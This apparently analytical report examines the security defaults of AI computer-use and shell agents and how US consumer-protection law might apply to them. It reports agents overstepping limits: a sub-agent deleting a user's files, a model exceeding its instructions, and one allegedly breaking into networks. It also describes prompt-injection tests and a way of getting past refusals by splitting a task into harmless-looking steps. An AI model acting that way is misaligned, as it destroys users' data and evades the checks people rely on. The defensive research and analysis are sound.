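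One reason to leave out approval requests is that answering them on a phone all day would be tedious. Another is that people would approve most dangerous commands anyway, as the Claude Code experiment suggests. These are good arguments against relying on approval requests, but they make a sandbox more important. The better argument for leaving the sandbox off is that it needs Docker and makes the assistant less useful until someone configures it.

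The command `openclaw security audit` checks, among other things, who can message the agent, which machines can connect, and whether a sandbox is configured but turned off. Each problem has a label. A non-technical user might guess that `gateway.bind_no_auth` means a missing login, but `tools.exec.security_full_configured` is much harder to understand. It means that the agent is allowed to run any command. The maintainers chose this setting as the default, and the guide recommends tightening it only if the user's "threat model" requires that. A beginner doesn't have a threat model and can't tell whether to ignore the warning.

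Adding `--fix` repairs some problems automatically. It closes group chats that are open to everyone, hides sensitive details in logs again and restricts who can read OpenClaw's files. The July guide calls these repairs "intentionally narrow", and they don't include turning on the sandbox. A user could paste the rest of the report into a chatbot for help, which would probably work for a missing password. It would work less well for choosing which folders the agent needs, because the chatbot has no information about what the user plans to do.

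The maintainers offer some advice that a beginner can follow. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* tells users to open the Gateway to other machines only once they can explain who can reach it and what those people can make the agent do, and to return to local access if in doubt. The July guide also contains settings to copy that keep the Gateway local and block shell commands and the file tools. A non-technical user could probably paste them in with some help, but the agent then couldn't clean up a folder. Most people would want to give the agent access to one folder and nothing else, which takes the most skill to set up.

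### Flaws, updates and official notices

Even good settings may not protect users if the software has serious flaws. By May, Pirch and colleagues had counted more than 100 OpenClaw entries in the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws, including 5 critical and 41 high-severity ones. The total partly reflects how many researchers were looking for flaws. A later audit by the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own account, reports that the maintainers fixed all the flaws that needed action.

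Public authorities have also published notices about OpenClaw. *CVE-2026-62228*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, dated 17 July 2026, describes a high-severity flaw in versions before 2026.6.5 that could let people with limited permissions make the agent do things they were not allowed to do. The notice is a technical catalogue entry, useful to an administrator who tracks version numbers. A private user would have to know that such notices exist, find the right one, and work out from phrases like "node exec approvals" that they need to update.

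### Paying someone else to configure it

Some products provide ready-made isolation for OpenClaw. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs the agent inside a restricted environment and stopped four of the five attacks in Pirch and colleagues' tests. Docker's disposable virtual machines can provide similar isolation. Users of these products don't have to design the isolation themselves, but they may still have to do technical work. Docker's instructions for OpenClaw, for example, are mostly terminal commands and code.

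Hosted versions go further, because a company runs OpenClaw on its own servers, chooses the settings and charges a subscription. A customer who instead rents an empty server, which Cruz notes can cost as little as $5, keeps the agent away from the files on their laptop but still has to make all five decisions. They also need remote access, which is what led people to expose their control panels. In SecurityScorecard's data, 45 per cent of the exposed installations were at Alibaba Cloud and 24.5 per cent at DigitalOcean, both of which rent out servers.

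A good host can manage the network settings, the login and the updates, but the agent still needs access to the customer's mailbox to answer e-mail. That access remains a risk, and the customer must now trust the host with it too. A non-technical customer also can't easily check whether the host has turned on the sandbox. But the customer at least has a contract with a business, whereas European law largely exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity.

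## Agents that operate the screen and the signed-in browser

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity all offer agents that can use a web browser by looking at the page, clicking and typing. Some can also operate any program on the desktop. These agents are harder to isolate than agents that run shell commands, because they can act in every account where the user is signed in. However, people with no technical training can follow clicks on a screen much more easily than they can read a command.

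### Why a click is hard to confine

When a sandboxed agent runs `rm` on a file outside its folder, the operating system can identify the file and block the command. Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool* describes a different process for agents that control the screen. The model receives a screenshot and returns an action, such as `left_click` at coordinates 512, 742. The developer's program performs the click and sends back a new screenshot, and the loop repeats.

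Those two numbers don't show whether the click will open a message or send money. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) points out that the effect depends on what is under the cursor, so software can't judge the action by its type alone. The operating system can't distinguish the actions either, because it passes the click to a browser that already has permission to use the network, and a payment and a search both leave the computer as encrypted traffic.

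A signed-in browser also lets the agent get around a file sandbox. When a user logs in, the website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user on later visits, so an agent in that browser needs no password. Even if a sandbox perfectly protected someone's documents folder, the agent could still delete the copies in their online storage. In OpenAI's desktop agent, the sandbox settings cover file edits and shell commands, while separate approvals determine which apps the agent may use. Approving the Mac's file manager presumably lets the agent delete files that the sandbox would have protected.

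Permission for a whole app is a crude limit, since approving a browser can mean approving a mailbox, a bank and several shops at once. It also has gaps. Anthropic's consumer guide *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that a link clicked in an e-mail program may open in Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude but can't stop the link from opening.

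Asking before each action is more precise, but only if the software asks every time. Claude can return several actions in one batch, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, and a single batch can complete a multistep operation. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want human confirmation to get it before every action in the batch.

Some mistakes are less serious when an agent operates the screen. A file that it drags to the trash usually stays there until someone empties it, whereas `rm` skips the trash. An office worker can also judge a request to send a report to a named person, because this requires paying attention and knowing the right address but not understanding the shell.

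### The vendor's browser or the user's own

One way to limit the agent is to give it a browser on the vendor's machines, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT's cloud browser. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks by default before it visits a new website. Users can instead let ChatGPT review each address and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or they can allow every site.

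MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* explains that the cloud browser can't access the tabs, cookies, history or passwords on the user's own computer. When a site requires a login, the agent pauses and the user fills in a secure form that the model can't read. A second model checks the login request for signs of phishing.

This arrangement suits non-technical users well, because they have nothing to configure and a tricked agent can't reach an account that the user has never opened there. But the protection shrinks with use, because the browser stays signed in to each account until the login expires. A regular user's cloud browser may soon be signed in to a mailbox, a calendar and a few shops, where the agent can do much the same damage as a local one. The agent can also keep working after the user has turned off the computer, when there may be nobody watching.

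OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that requires people to supervise the agent on certain sites. It still advises users to monitor the agent, because these measures don't remove all the risk.

Atlas, OpenAI's browser, instead let the agent work in the user's browsing session. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent could not download files, install extensions or reach other apps, and it paused on sensitive sites such as banks to make sure the user was watching. A logged-out mode kept it away from existing cookies, but only if the user chose it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that OpenAI would close Atlas on 9 August and move its agent into the ChatGPT desktop app.

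OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes three plug-ins for the ChatGPT desktop app: one for a built-in browser, one for the user's own Chrome, and one for other desktop programs. The built-in browser keeps its own logins, so the user starts signed out. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends it for public pages and suggests Chrome for tasks that need existing logins. Before such a task, users should check which account is active. The Chrome extension also gets permission to change bookmarks and manage downloads, although OpenAI adds its own confirmations and site lists.

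Anthropic's main browser agent, Claude in Chrome, works in the user's own browser. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* advertises that it uses "your existing logins". Claude originally needed approval for every action, but now it relies on the same automatic check as Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists this check as the default in the Cowork side panel. If a user switches to another mode, the panel keeps that choice for later sessions, so someone who chooses "Skip all approvals" for one tedious job will start the next one without the automatic check.

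The table shows what each agent can reach and when it has to involve the user. The entry for OpenAI's built-in browser also draws on OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

| Agent | Accounts within reach | Default | Further confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cloud browser | Those the user has opened there | Asks before each new website | The user handles logins |
| OpenAI's built-in browser | Those the user has opened there | Asks before using a website | Purchases, deletions, sharing personal information |
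| OpenAI in the user's Chrome | All those signed in | Off until the user installs it | OpenAI's own confirmations and site lists |
| OpenAI on the desktop | Those in approved apps | Off until installed, then asks for each app | Sometimes, before sensitive or disruptive actions |
| Claude in Chrome | All those signed in | An automatic check of each action | Sensitive information, authorisations, changes to permissions |
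| Claude on the desktop | Those in approved apps | Off until enabled, then asks for each app | Taking over the full screen |

The permissions guide for Claude in Chrome also prohibits purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions, and these rules should hold in every mode. But no automatic check runs in "Skip all approvals" mode, so there the rules may depend mainly on the model's training.

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* strongly advises against using the agent for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or sites that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, the last category includes almost any mailbox. The guide also warns against using it with work accounts that hold sensitive company data, but the product announcement recommends Claude for internal dashboards and vendor portals. As with Cowork, users who follow the safety advice give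 up much of what Anthropic advertises.

Almost anyone can follow one of the guide's recommendations, which is to use a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts. A profile takes a few clicks to create, and the user can easily see which accounts are open in it. But a new profile lacks the existing logins that make the product convenient. It gives the user roughly the separation that OpenAI's built-in browser has by default.

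Anthropic has good evidence that its defences against prompt injection have improved. Its current test uses attacks by professional testers. Without additional safeguards, 17.6 per cent of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 3.8 per cent for Opus 5. With the content filters and the classifier switched on, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Fable 5. These results don't cover mistakes the agent makes when it isn't under attack, or users who have turned off the classifier.

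### A virtual machine for developers and a warning for consumers

Anthropic has given developers the same advice since it first released computer use in October 2024. Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)*, the original documentation, recommended four precautions:

1. Run the agent in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges.
2. Keep sensitive data, such as login details, away from it.
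3. Limit its internet access to a list of permitted sites.
4. Have a person confirm decisions with real consequences.

The current developer guide repeats all four almost word for word. It also says that computer use "requires a sandboxed computing environment", and Anthropic's example runs in a Docker container. Developers who build the feature into a product should tell customers about the risks and get their consent before enabling it.

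Anthropic brought the same ability to consumers on 23 March 2026. *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) announced that Claude could open files, use the browser and run developer tools "with no setup required". The consumer guide states that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications", but it does not suggest using a virtual machine.

The other three precautions are weaker for consumers. Users have to protect sensitive data themselves by closing files and refusing Claude access to banking, health and government apps. Permissions for each app replace the list of permitted sites, with investment and cryptocurrency apps blocked by default. Users confirm Claude's access to a new app, but not necessarily what it does inside the app. Anthropic warns in its Cowork safety guide that computer use lacks the permission checks that apply to other Cowork tools.

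The difference has a reasonable explanation. A developer may run thousands of unattended sessions on machines that no one else uses, while a consumer wants help with the programs and files already on their desktop, which an agent in an empty virtual machine couldn't use. Anthropic also gives consumers app permissions and scanning for injected instructions, much of which developers have to build themselves.

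This explains why Anthropic dropped the virtual machine, but it doesn't make the consumer's computer safer. Anthropic gives the strictest advice to the people most able to limit the damage, and a warning to everyone else. A separate user account on the same computer would be a simpler compromise, since it could hold copies of a few files and none of the owner's logins. Microsoft's separate workspace for agents in Windows is similar. Anthropic's consumer guide doesn't suggest a separate account, although many families already know how to create one.

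The feature is also available only on individual plans. Anthropic doesn't explain why Team and Enterprise customers, who often have an administrator to configure such features, can't use it yet.

### Harm from harmless instructions

Even a careful request can lead to harm when the danger is on the screen. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with OS-Blind, a benchmark of 300 tasks with harmless-sounding instructions. The benchmark runs on a simulated Linux desktop with eight applications, including Chrome, LibreOffice and an imitation of Gmail.

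The tasks fall into 12 categories. In 159 tasks, the agent encounters something hostile or illegal, such as a phishing page or a fake pop-up. In the other 141, everything looks normal but carrying out the request does harm, for instance by sending an outsider a document that contains passwords. The researchers counted only actual harm as failure, so an agent could open a phishing page and still pass if it didn't enter personal information. Each agent attempted each task three times and failed the task if any run caused harm.

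All six open-source models failed more than 90 per cent of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 73 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 48 per cent. Sonnet's failure rate rose to 92.7 per cent when it operated the screen in the CoAct-1 system and GPT-5 planned the work.

The scoring makes these rates higher than the risk in a single attempt. Opus did harm in all three runs on 89 tasks, about 30 per cent, so its average failure rate per run is between 30 and 48 per cent. Every task also contains a trap, so the results don't measure how often ordinary work goes wrong. Some of the failures, such as forwarding an abusive message or writing a guide to a betting site, would hardly injure the user. The Claude models date from 2025, and the study doesn't cover their successors.

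Its findings on how agents fail are probably more lasting. The Claude models almost always refused at the first step or not at all. Splitting up a job made failure more likely. Ding and colleagues retested Sonnet on 43 tasks that it had refused on its own but carried out within CoAct-1. It failed 27.9 per cent of them when given the original request, but 79.1 per cent when given the planner's list of small steps, because no single step looked dangerous. Codex's "ultra" mode, in which a sub-agent deleted most of Matt Shumer's files, also divides work among models, although the study didn't test it.

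A watchful user could have prevented some of the failures. The researchers note that many of the phishing pages and pop-ups are obvious to people, yet Sonnet clicked to trust the pop-up in 94 per cent of those tasks. This is an argument for OpenAI's watch mode. Watching would help much less with the code injection tasks, where both Claude models ran set-up scripts without reading them, because a non-technical user couldn't have checked those scripts.

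The available defences helped only partly. On 50 tasks that Opus had failed every time, an added safety instruction cut its failure rate from 100 to 50 per cent and Sonnet's from 98 to 84 per cent. MirrorGuard, a program that monitors the agent and intervenes, reduced the failures of one open-source model from 100 to 24 per cent, but in a separate test it refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks. Many people would switch off a safeguard that blocked nearly half their work, just as Codex users left the sandbox because of its interruptions.

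### Hiding the untrusted parts of the screen

Seip and colleagues try to stop prompt injection without asking the user to approve each risky step. Their system, SA-CUA, which they presented in October 2026, works roughly as follows:

1. For each type of page or program, a language model writes rules that identify the parts only the operator can change, such as a menu bar. Posts, messages and reviews count as untrusted.
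2. The software blacks out everything else before the screenshot reaches the model that plans and acts. It also blocks clicks and typing in the blacked-out areas.
3. A second model can read the whole screen but can't act. It can return only a specific type of value, such as an e-mail address, and the planning model can't see that value at first.
4. Before the agent may use the value for anything consequential, the software compares it with a trusted source, such as the user's request or contact book.

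In one test, the user wants to send a confidential sales report to a colleague named Lisa Wong, and an attacker has written from a similar address at Gmail. The fake address is correctly formatted, so a type check would accept it, but it doesn't match the contact book. Claude Sonnet 5, tested with its normal safeguards but without SA-CUA, sent the report to the impostor in two of ten difficult tasks. Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks, although ten attempts can't rule out a failure rate as high as one in four.

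No attack succeeded against SA-CUA in 185 tasks, with either of two planning models. In the 65 tasks where the attack was disguised as a necessary step, attacks succeeded against unprotected agents in 46 per cent with one model and 38 per cent with the other. SA-CUA still completed more than 80 per cent of the legitimate work in those tasks. In a separate test of the blacking-out on 160 hand-labelled screens, the rules exposed none of the roughly 6,500 untrusted items that could have contained free text.

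This protection makes the agent much less useful. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the planning model, SA-CUA completed 14 of 36 ordinary desktop tasks, compared with 21 for the unprotected agent. On 99 web tasks, it completed 49, compared with 91 for the unprotected agent. It also blacked out more than half of the trusted items on the screen and processed at least four times as much text. Its rules make some tasks impossible. For example, an agent buying a laptop that meets a certain condition may have to rely on the seller's description, which no trusted source can confirm.

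SA-CUA is also limited to protecting against manipulation by outsiders. The researchers acknowledge that the agent could still reveal confidential information on its own, for instance in a public post. SA-CUA would therefore do little to prevent the leak in the OS-Blind task where the agent forwards a document full of passwords.

### Who could write the list of trusted sites

SA-CUA spares users the stream of approval requests, but they must first list the websites and e-mail contacts they trust. This takes no programming, and most people know who their colleagues are, but they may find it harder to record the exact addresses. In another test, a supplier's real address ends in acme-supplies.com and the impostor's in acme-suppliers.com. A user who compiled the list from an inbox already containing the fake invoice could easily copy the wrong one.

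Websites are harder still. Trusting a site in this system means trusting its operator, while the software hides what other people have posted there. Few users would think of this distinction. Even the researchers treated GitHub as a reliable reference, although anyone can publish there, because some tasks would otherwise have been impossible. The user also has to update the list whenever they find a new shop or doctor. If the agent refuses to continue, the user will probably add whatever site it names, much as OpenClaw users turned on the insecure setting named in an error message.

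Users have to phrase their requests carefully too. A classifier rejects tasks such as "follow the instructions on screen", because they leave nothing trusted to check the agent's actions against. Users only need to describe their goal, which most people could learn to do, but this adds effort to a product that appeals to people because it saves effort.

An employer could maintain the list of permitted sites for its staff. Anthropic already lets administrators restrict Claude in Chrome to approved sites, and it recommends a short list for organisations that handle sensitive data. A vendor could give private users a starting list of well-known banks, shops and public services, but it would then be deciding which businesses its customers' agents may deal with, and it wouldn't know which local businesses to include, such as each user's dentist. At present Anthropic maintains a list of blocked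 sites and asks users to report any it has missed. A dangerous site missing from that list stays open to the agent, which is worse than the inconvenience of leaving a safe site off a list of permitted ones.

The most practical way to build a list of trusted sources may be to use records people already have. A password manager stores the exact addresses of sites where the user has accounts, and a phone stores the user's contacts. The agent's software could propose a list from these and ask the user to confirm it in plain language, leaving out anyone who has only written to the user and never received a reply. Seip and colleagues set up the trusted sources for their tests themselves, so their results don't show how well SA-CUA would work with a list made this way or typed in by an ordinary user.

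## United States law: misleading safety claims and harm that users cannot avoid

Vendors of computer-use agents often advertise their products for a task on one page and advise against that use on another. In the United States, such a vendor could face a claim under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5, has used it against companies whose default settings exposed their customers' files, although the section does not mention software or default settings. Deception and unfairness are separate grounds for a claim, and users' technical skill matters to both.

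### When a claim is deceptive

The FTC (1983) explained in a policy statement how it decides whether a practice is deceptive. Three conditions must hold:

1. A statement, an omission or some other practice is likely to mislead people. The FTC does not have to show that it misled anyone.
2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what people buy or what they do with the product.

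When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. It judges a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know, and it takes into account that terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to promises of a cure. A developer who reads "Full access" in a menu may understand that the sandbox is off, while an office worker may understand only that the agent will stop asking questions. By the same reasoning, a vendor that starts selling a programmers' tool to everyone may have to explain more, even if the tool hasn't changed.

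The test also protects vendors. The FTC does not hold a company responsible for every foolish reading of its claims, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A vendor also does not have to list every risk, because leaving something out is deceptive only if people needed the information to avoid being misled by a claim or by their own reasonable expectations.

A warning may come too late or in the wrong place. The FTC points out that many people read only the headline, so accurate text further down or a routine disclaimer may not correct a false one. A help article that customers have to search for is probably a weaker defense for the vendor than fine print, which at least appears on the same page as the claim.

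### When harm is unfair

Even without a false claim, a practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC set out this test in 1980, and according to an FTC speech on its history, Congress wrote the principles into the Act in 1994.

In the 1980 statement, the FTC accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. Emotional harm ordinarily doesn't count as substantial. This could be a problem for someone who has lost family photographs, because their value is mostly sentimental, whereas a week's lost work can be valued in money.

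The FTC also acknowledged that people can in some sense avoid almost any injury, for instance by hiring experts to test every product before they buy it, but such precautions may be too expensive to be practical. Similarly, a non-technical user would have to pay someone or spend a long time learning to build a virtual machine, and few people would call that a reasonable precaution for having an agent tidy a folder. The FTC was writing about expense, so applying its argument to skill extends it slightly.

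Vendors can reasonably reply that nobody has to use an agent. The FTC normally relies on consumers to compare products and avoid unsatisfactory ones, and it says it does not bring unfairness cases to second-guess their decisions. If a vendor clearly warns customers before they start that the agent may delete files, a customer who gives the agent access to the only copy of a file has accepted a known risk. Stricter rules would also burden customers who understand the risk and want the convenience.

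This reply depends on the quality of the warning. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2011) against FrostWire, a file-sharing company, describes an Android app that by default shared with strangers the photos, videos and music already on a phone. Users could have prevented this by unticking the box for each type of file on a screen at the end of the setup. The FTC nevertheless alleged that many users could not reasonably avoid the sharing, because the screen did not adequately explain what the boxes did and experience with other software would not have told them. Someone with 200 photos who wanted to share ten had to share all of them and then withdraw 190 one at a time, using a lock icon that the app never explained.

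So the FTC did not consider it enough to offer a safe setting. But a plain warning on the same screen would have weakened its case, because much of the complaint was about poor explanation. FrostWire settled, and the FTC announced that the order would bar default settings likely to cause accidental sharing. The FTC also said that a complaint is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

The FTC sued FrostWire even though its apps were free, so the case is relevant to free agents such as OpenClaw. But a company made FrostWire, and it is less clear how far Section 5 would reach volunteers who publish free software.

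### ASUS and the unexplained default

ASUS, a Taiwanese hardware company, sold home routers with a feature called AiDisk, which let customers plug in a storage drive and reach their files from elsewhere. ASUS advertised this as a way to "safely secure and access your treasured data". According to the FTC, the default setting gave everyone on the internet access to the drive, and ASUS did not explain this. The FTC announced a settlement in February 2016.

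ASUS called its default file-sharing setting "limitless access". According to a letter from the FTC (2016), many customers chose it during setup and accidentally shared their files without password protection. Like "Full access" in Codex, the name sounds like a benefit to the owner. Every router also came with "admin" as both username and password, and ASUS let customers keep them. Cua's shortcut for creating a virtual machine has the same weakness, because it leaves "lume" as both username and password.

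In February 2014, hackers used easily available tools to get into more than 12,900 customers' drives. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* says that some customers found their files listed in a major search engine. One customer reported that thieves had used the tax returns and Social Security numbers he kept on his drive to run up thousands of dollars in fraudulent charges.

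The FTC charged ASUS with both deception and unfairness. One of its objections was that ASUS did not "implement secure default settings or, at the least, provide sufficient information" that "would ensure" customers did not expose their data by accident. An agent vendor could rely on this wording to offer an explanation instead of a safe default, but a notice that most customers overlook wouldn't ensure this.

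The settlement required ASUS to run a security programme for 20 years, obtain an independent assessment every two years, and consider default settings when it designed and tested software. ASUS also had to notify customers directly about security updates. The terms the FTC summarised included no payment to the customers whose files had leaked.

The ASUS case is the FTC's closest precedent for a case about an agent's defaults, but the company settled, so no court decided whether the default alone was illegal. The FTC had also objected to other failings, including unrepaired software flaws. In addition, the harm came from intruders. When an agent deletes its owner's files by mistake, no intruder is involved, and the FTC would have to argue that the vendor's choice of default caused the loss. The wording of the unfairness test allows this argument, but the ASUS case does not show whether it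 would succeed.

### D-Link and the need for actual harm

The FTC did less well against D-Link, which sold routers and internet-connected cameras and contested the suit. The FTC sued in 2017 over flaws such as passwords built permanently into the software. That September, a federal judge dismissed three of the six counts, including the unfairness count.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion to Dismiss* dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified a single customer whose data had been stolen or whose camera had been broken into, although it said the flaws had existed since 2011. The judge called this "a mere possibility of injury at best". The court rejected D-Link's broader arguments that Section 5 does not cover data security and that the FTC must issue rules before it sues. The law firm WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses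 FTC's "Unfairness" Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer* connects the ruling with an earlier case in which a federal appeals court doubted that a low-probability harm could count as "likely".

A case about agents would start from a better position because Matt Shumer and others lost their files. The dispute would probably be about scale. OpenAI called the Codex deletions extremely rare, whereas the ASUS hackers reached thousands of drives. The FTC's 1980 statement sets no minimum number of victims, so a few severe losses might be enough, but a vendor would contest that.

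The judge also suggested that the FTC could show injury even without an attack, because customers who buy a device that is less secure than advertised have arguably lost money, and small losses add up across many customers. This argument could help the FTC against a vendor that charges for an agent and advertises its protections. According to the National Law Review, the FTC did not amend its complaint to try it against D-Link.

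Three deception counts survived, including one about D-Link's statements on its security policies and practices. According to the National Law Review, the FTC's deception counts also challenged the claim that the routers were "easy to secure". This claim is more relevant to agents because it concerns how little skill the buyer needs. A vendor that described an agent as easy to sandbox could face a similar complaint if customers first had to install Docker and edit a configuration file.

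The judge was stricter about a camera brochure with the word "SECURITY" printed in a corner. Reasonable buyers would take this to mean that the camera guards a home, not that it resists hackers. A vendor that makes no safety claims is therefore harder to sue for deception than one that advertises its protections, even if its product is more dangerous. The FTC can still bring an unfairness claim against the silent vendor, but it then has to prove the injury.

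D-Link's security policy ended with a disclaimer that left readers to judge whether its information was suitable. The judge said that disclaimers do not automatically protect deceptive statements, and that this one was an attempt to "dump on the consumer all of the risk" that D-Link's claims were false. Agent vendors also say that users are responsible for what the agent does. Vendors are in a better position than D-Link if their warnings describe specific dangers and give advice that users can follow, because such warnings inform users as well as shifting the blame to them.

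D-Link settled with the FTC in July 2019 and was required to look for likely threats during design, test products before release, provide automatic updates and undergo independent assessments every two years for ten years. D-Link Systems (2019) stressed that the order did not find it liable for anything.

### An agent for personal files

Suppose a company sells an agent by subscription to people who do not program. The advertisement reads, "Point it at your personal documents and come back to a tidy folder." In a help article, the company advises against giving the agent sensitive files and recommends backups. By default, the agent can permanently delete anything in the folder without asking. Maria connects a folder that contains her tax returns, and the agent deletes half of them.

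The advertising and warnings in this invented example resemble Cowork's, but Cowork has stronger protections, including a request for approval before most permanent deletions. Applying the two tests to invented facts shows which facts matter, but not that any real product is illegal.

For deception, the argument would go like this:

1. The advertisement mentions personal documents, so an ordinary reader would expect the agent to be suitable for them. The FTC's 1983 statement supports this, because it treats a sale as an implied promise that the product is fit for its purpose. The company could answer that the advertisement makes no claim about safety, and that plenty of personal documents are not sensitive.
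2. The help article contradicts that expectation, but Maria had no reason to look for it. If the app had shown the same warning when she connected the folder, the claim would be much weaker. It might not disappear, because the FTC holds that a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer learns the truth later.
3. The missing information is probably material, since it concerns safety and the product's main purpose. The FTC also presumes materiality if the seller knew that ordinary customers would need the information. The help article is evidence that the company knew.

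The same article can therefore help the company as a disclosure and count against it as proof of what it knew. Publishing no warnings would not necessarily be safer for a vendor, because the FTC can also presume materiality when a seller only should have known.

The FTC would have a simpler case if the advertisement expressly said that deletion always needs approval. It would not have to argue about what the words implied, and it would presume that the claim was material. The unqualified promise on Cowork's product page is also express. Whether it would mislead a reasonable customer might depend on how prominently Anthropic explains the exception for actions on the screen.

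The first condition for unfairness is substantial injury. Maria has lost records that could be expensive to replace, but the FTC would also consider how many other customers had similar losses. The second condition is harder to assess because it depends on whether she could reasonably have avoided the loss.

| Precaution | What Maria needed | Would it have saved the tax returns? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave sensitive files out of the folder | The warning | Yes, but the agent couldn't do the advertised job on them |
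| Connect a copy and keep the originals elsewhere | The warning and some disk space | Yes |
| Check every command | Knowledge of the shell, and an agent that asks | Only if she noticed the mistake |
| Run the agent in a virtual machine | The skill to build one | No, if she gave it write access to the folder |

Maria could have copied the folder without any technical skill, so the company has a fair argument that she could have avoided the loss. The argument is weaker because she first had to learn that she needed a copy. If the agent had run without a sandbox and deleted files elsewhere on her computer, her case would have been much stronger, because copying the one folder would not have protected her and setting up a virtual machine or a sandbox would have required skills she lacked. A full backup would still have helped, and the company would surely point this out.

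The last condition is that the benefits do not outweigh the injury. A safer default would preserve most of the benefit the company would cite, which is the hours its agent saves. For example, an agent that moves files to the trash instead of erasing them can still tidy a folder. It can do so without asking extra questions, so users would not get annoyed by prompts and turn the setting off. In the FrostWire complaint, the FTC likewise considered what the particular design and defaults offered consumers, and said that a safer version needed little extra programming.

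Deception looks like the stronger claim on these facts, mainly because the warning was so far from the advertisement. Moving the warning into the app would help the company defend against both claims.

### What the FTC has pursued so far

The FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated abilities. In August 2025 the FTC asked a federal court to stop Air AI, which had advertised a "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service staff. The FTC alleged that the company also made false promises about earnings and refunds, and that some customers lost as much as $250,000. The complaint did not address damage the software might cause or its default settings. But the FTC counted small business owners as consumers, and the same approach could perhaps help a freelancer whose computer-use agent loses a client's files.

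On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers, and invited comments until 31 July. Its main concern was undisclosed ideological aims, including changes that companies make to comply with state laws (FTC, 2026). According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, the theory is that customers reasonably expect an AI system to try to give accurate and useful answers, so a company deceives them if it deliberately designs the system to pursue something else without telling them.

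The proposal distinguishes such steering from errors caused by the limits of the technology, which generally do not raise the same concern. An agent that misunderstands "clean up this folder" makes that kind of error. The vendor's decision to let the agent erase files without asking is a deliberate design choice, but it has no hidden aim. The proposal therefore leaves defaults largely to the older tests of deception and unfairness.

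The FTC's disclosure standard could still matter. National Law Review's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026) reports that a disclosure must be prominent enough to counter any contrary impression from the marketing or the product's design. Inside Privacy adds that a company cannot bury the disclosure in its terms of service. If the FTC applied the same standard to safety warnings, a separate help article would rarely be enough.

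No public FTC case appears to concern the safety defaults of a computer-use agent. An investigation could be under way, since the FTC does not confirm or deny non-public investigations. But a vendor that wants to know whether its defaults are legal can rely only on the general tests and on settlements about older products.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can act under their own consumer protection laws without waiting for the FTC. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately but coordinated their suits, used the same outside lawyers and included long identical passages. Florida had sued in June.

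The states' argument about safety claims is close to the FTC's deception test. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and not adequately disclosing known risks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement by Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird: "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice." OpenAI responded that no system can be perfect, that it had built protections for different ages, including parental controls, and that it would keep adding safeguards.

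These allegations concern conversations, especially with children, not agents that delete files. A state could make a similar argument about an agent if the vendor called it safe while the vendor's own tests or incident reports showed otherwise. Before the July deletions, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 disclosed that Sol overstepped its instructions more often than its predecessor. OpenAI could cite this disclosure as an honest warning, but a state could ask why ordinary customers had to find it in a technical document.

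The states are also asking for more than the FTC obtained from ASUS. Besides changes to ChatGPT, they want civil penalties and damages. Some of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values. A court could reject any of these demands, but if the states won damages for misleading safety claims, agent vendors would have a stronger financial reason to check their advertising against their safety guides.

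The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes another group of states, 15 in all, that demanded information about an experimental OpenAI model. The model allegedly broke into several networks in July 2026, including that of the AI company Hugging Face. The states were not suing over a default setting, but the incident shows a limit to the argument that warnings and free choice protect people. Hugging Face could not have avoided the harm by reading OpenAI's safety advice or declining to use the model.

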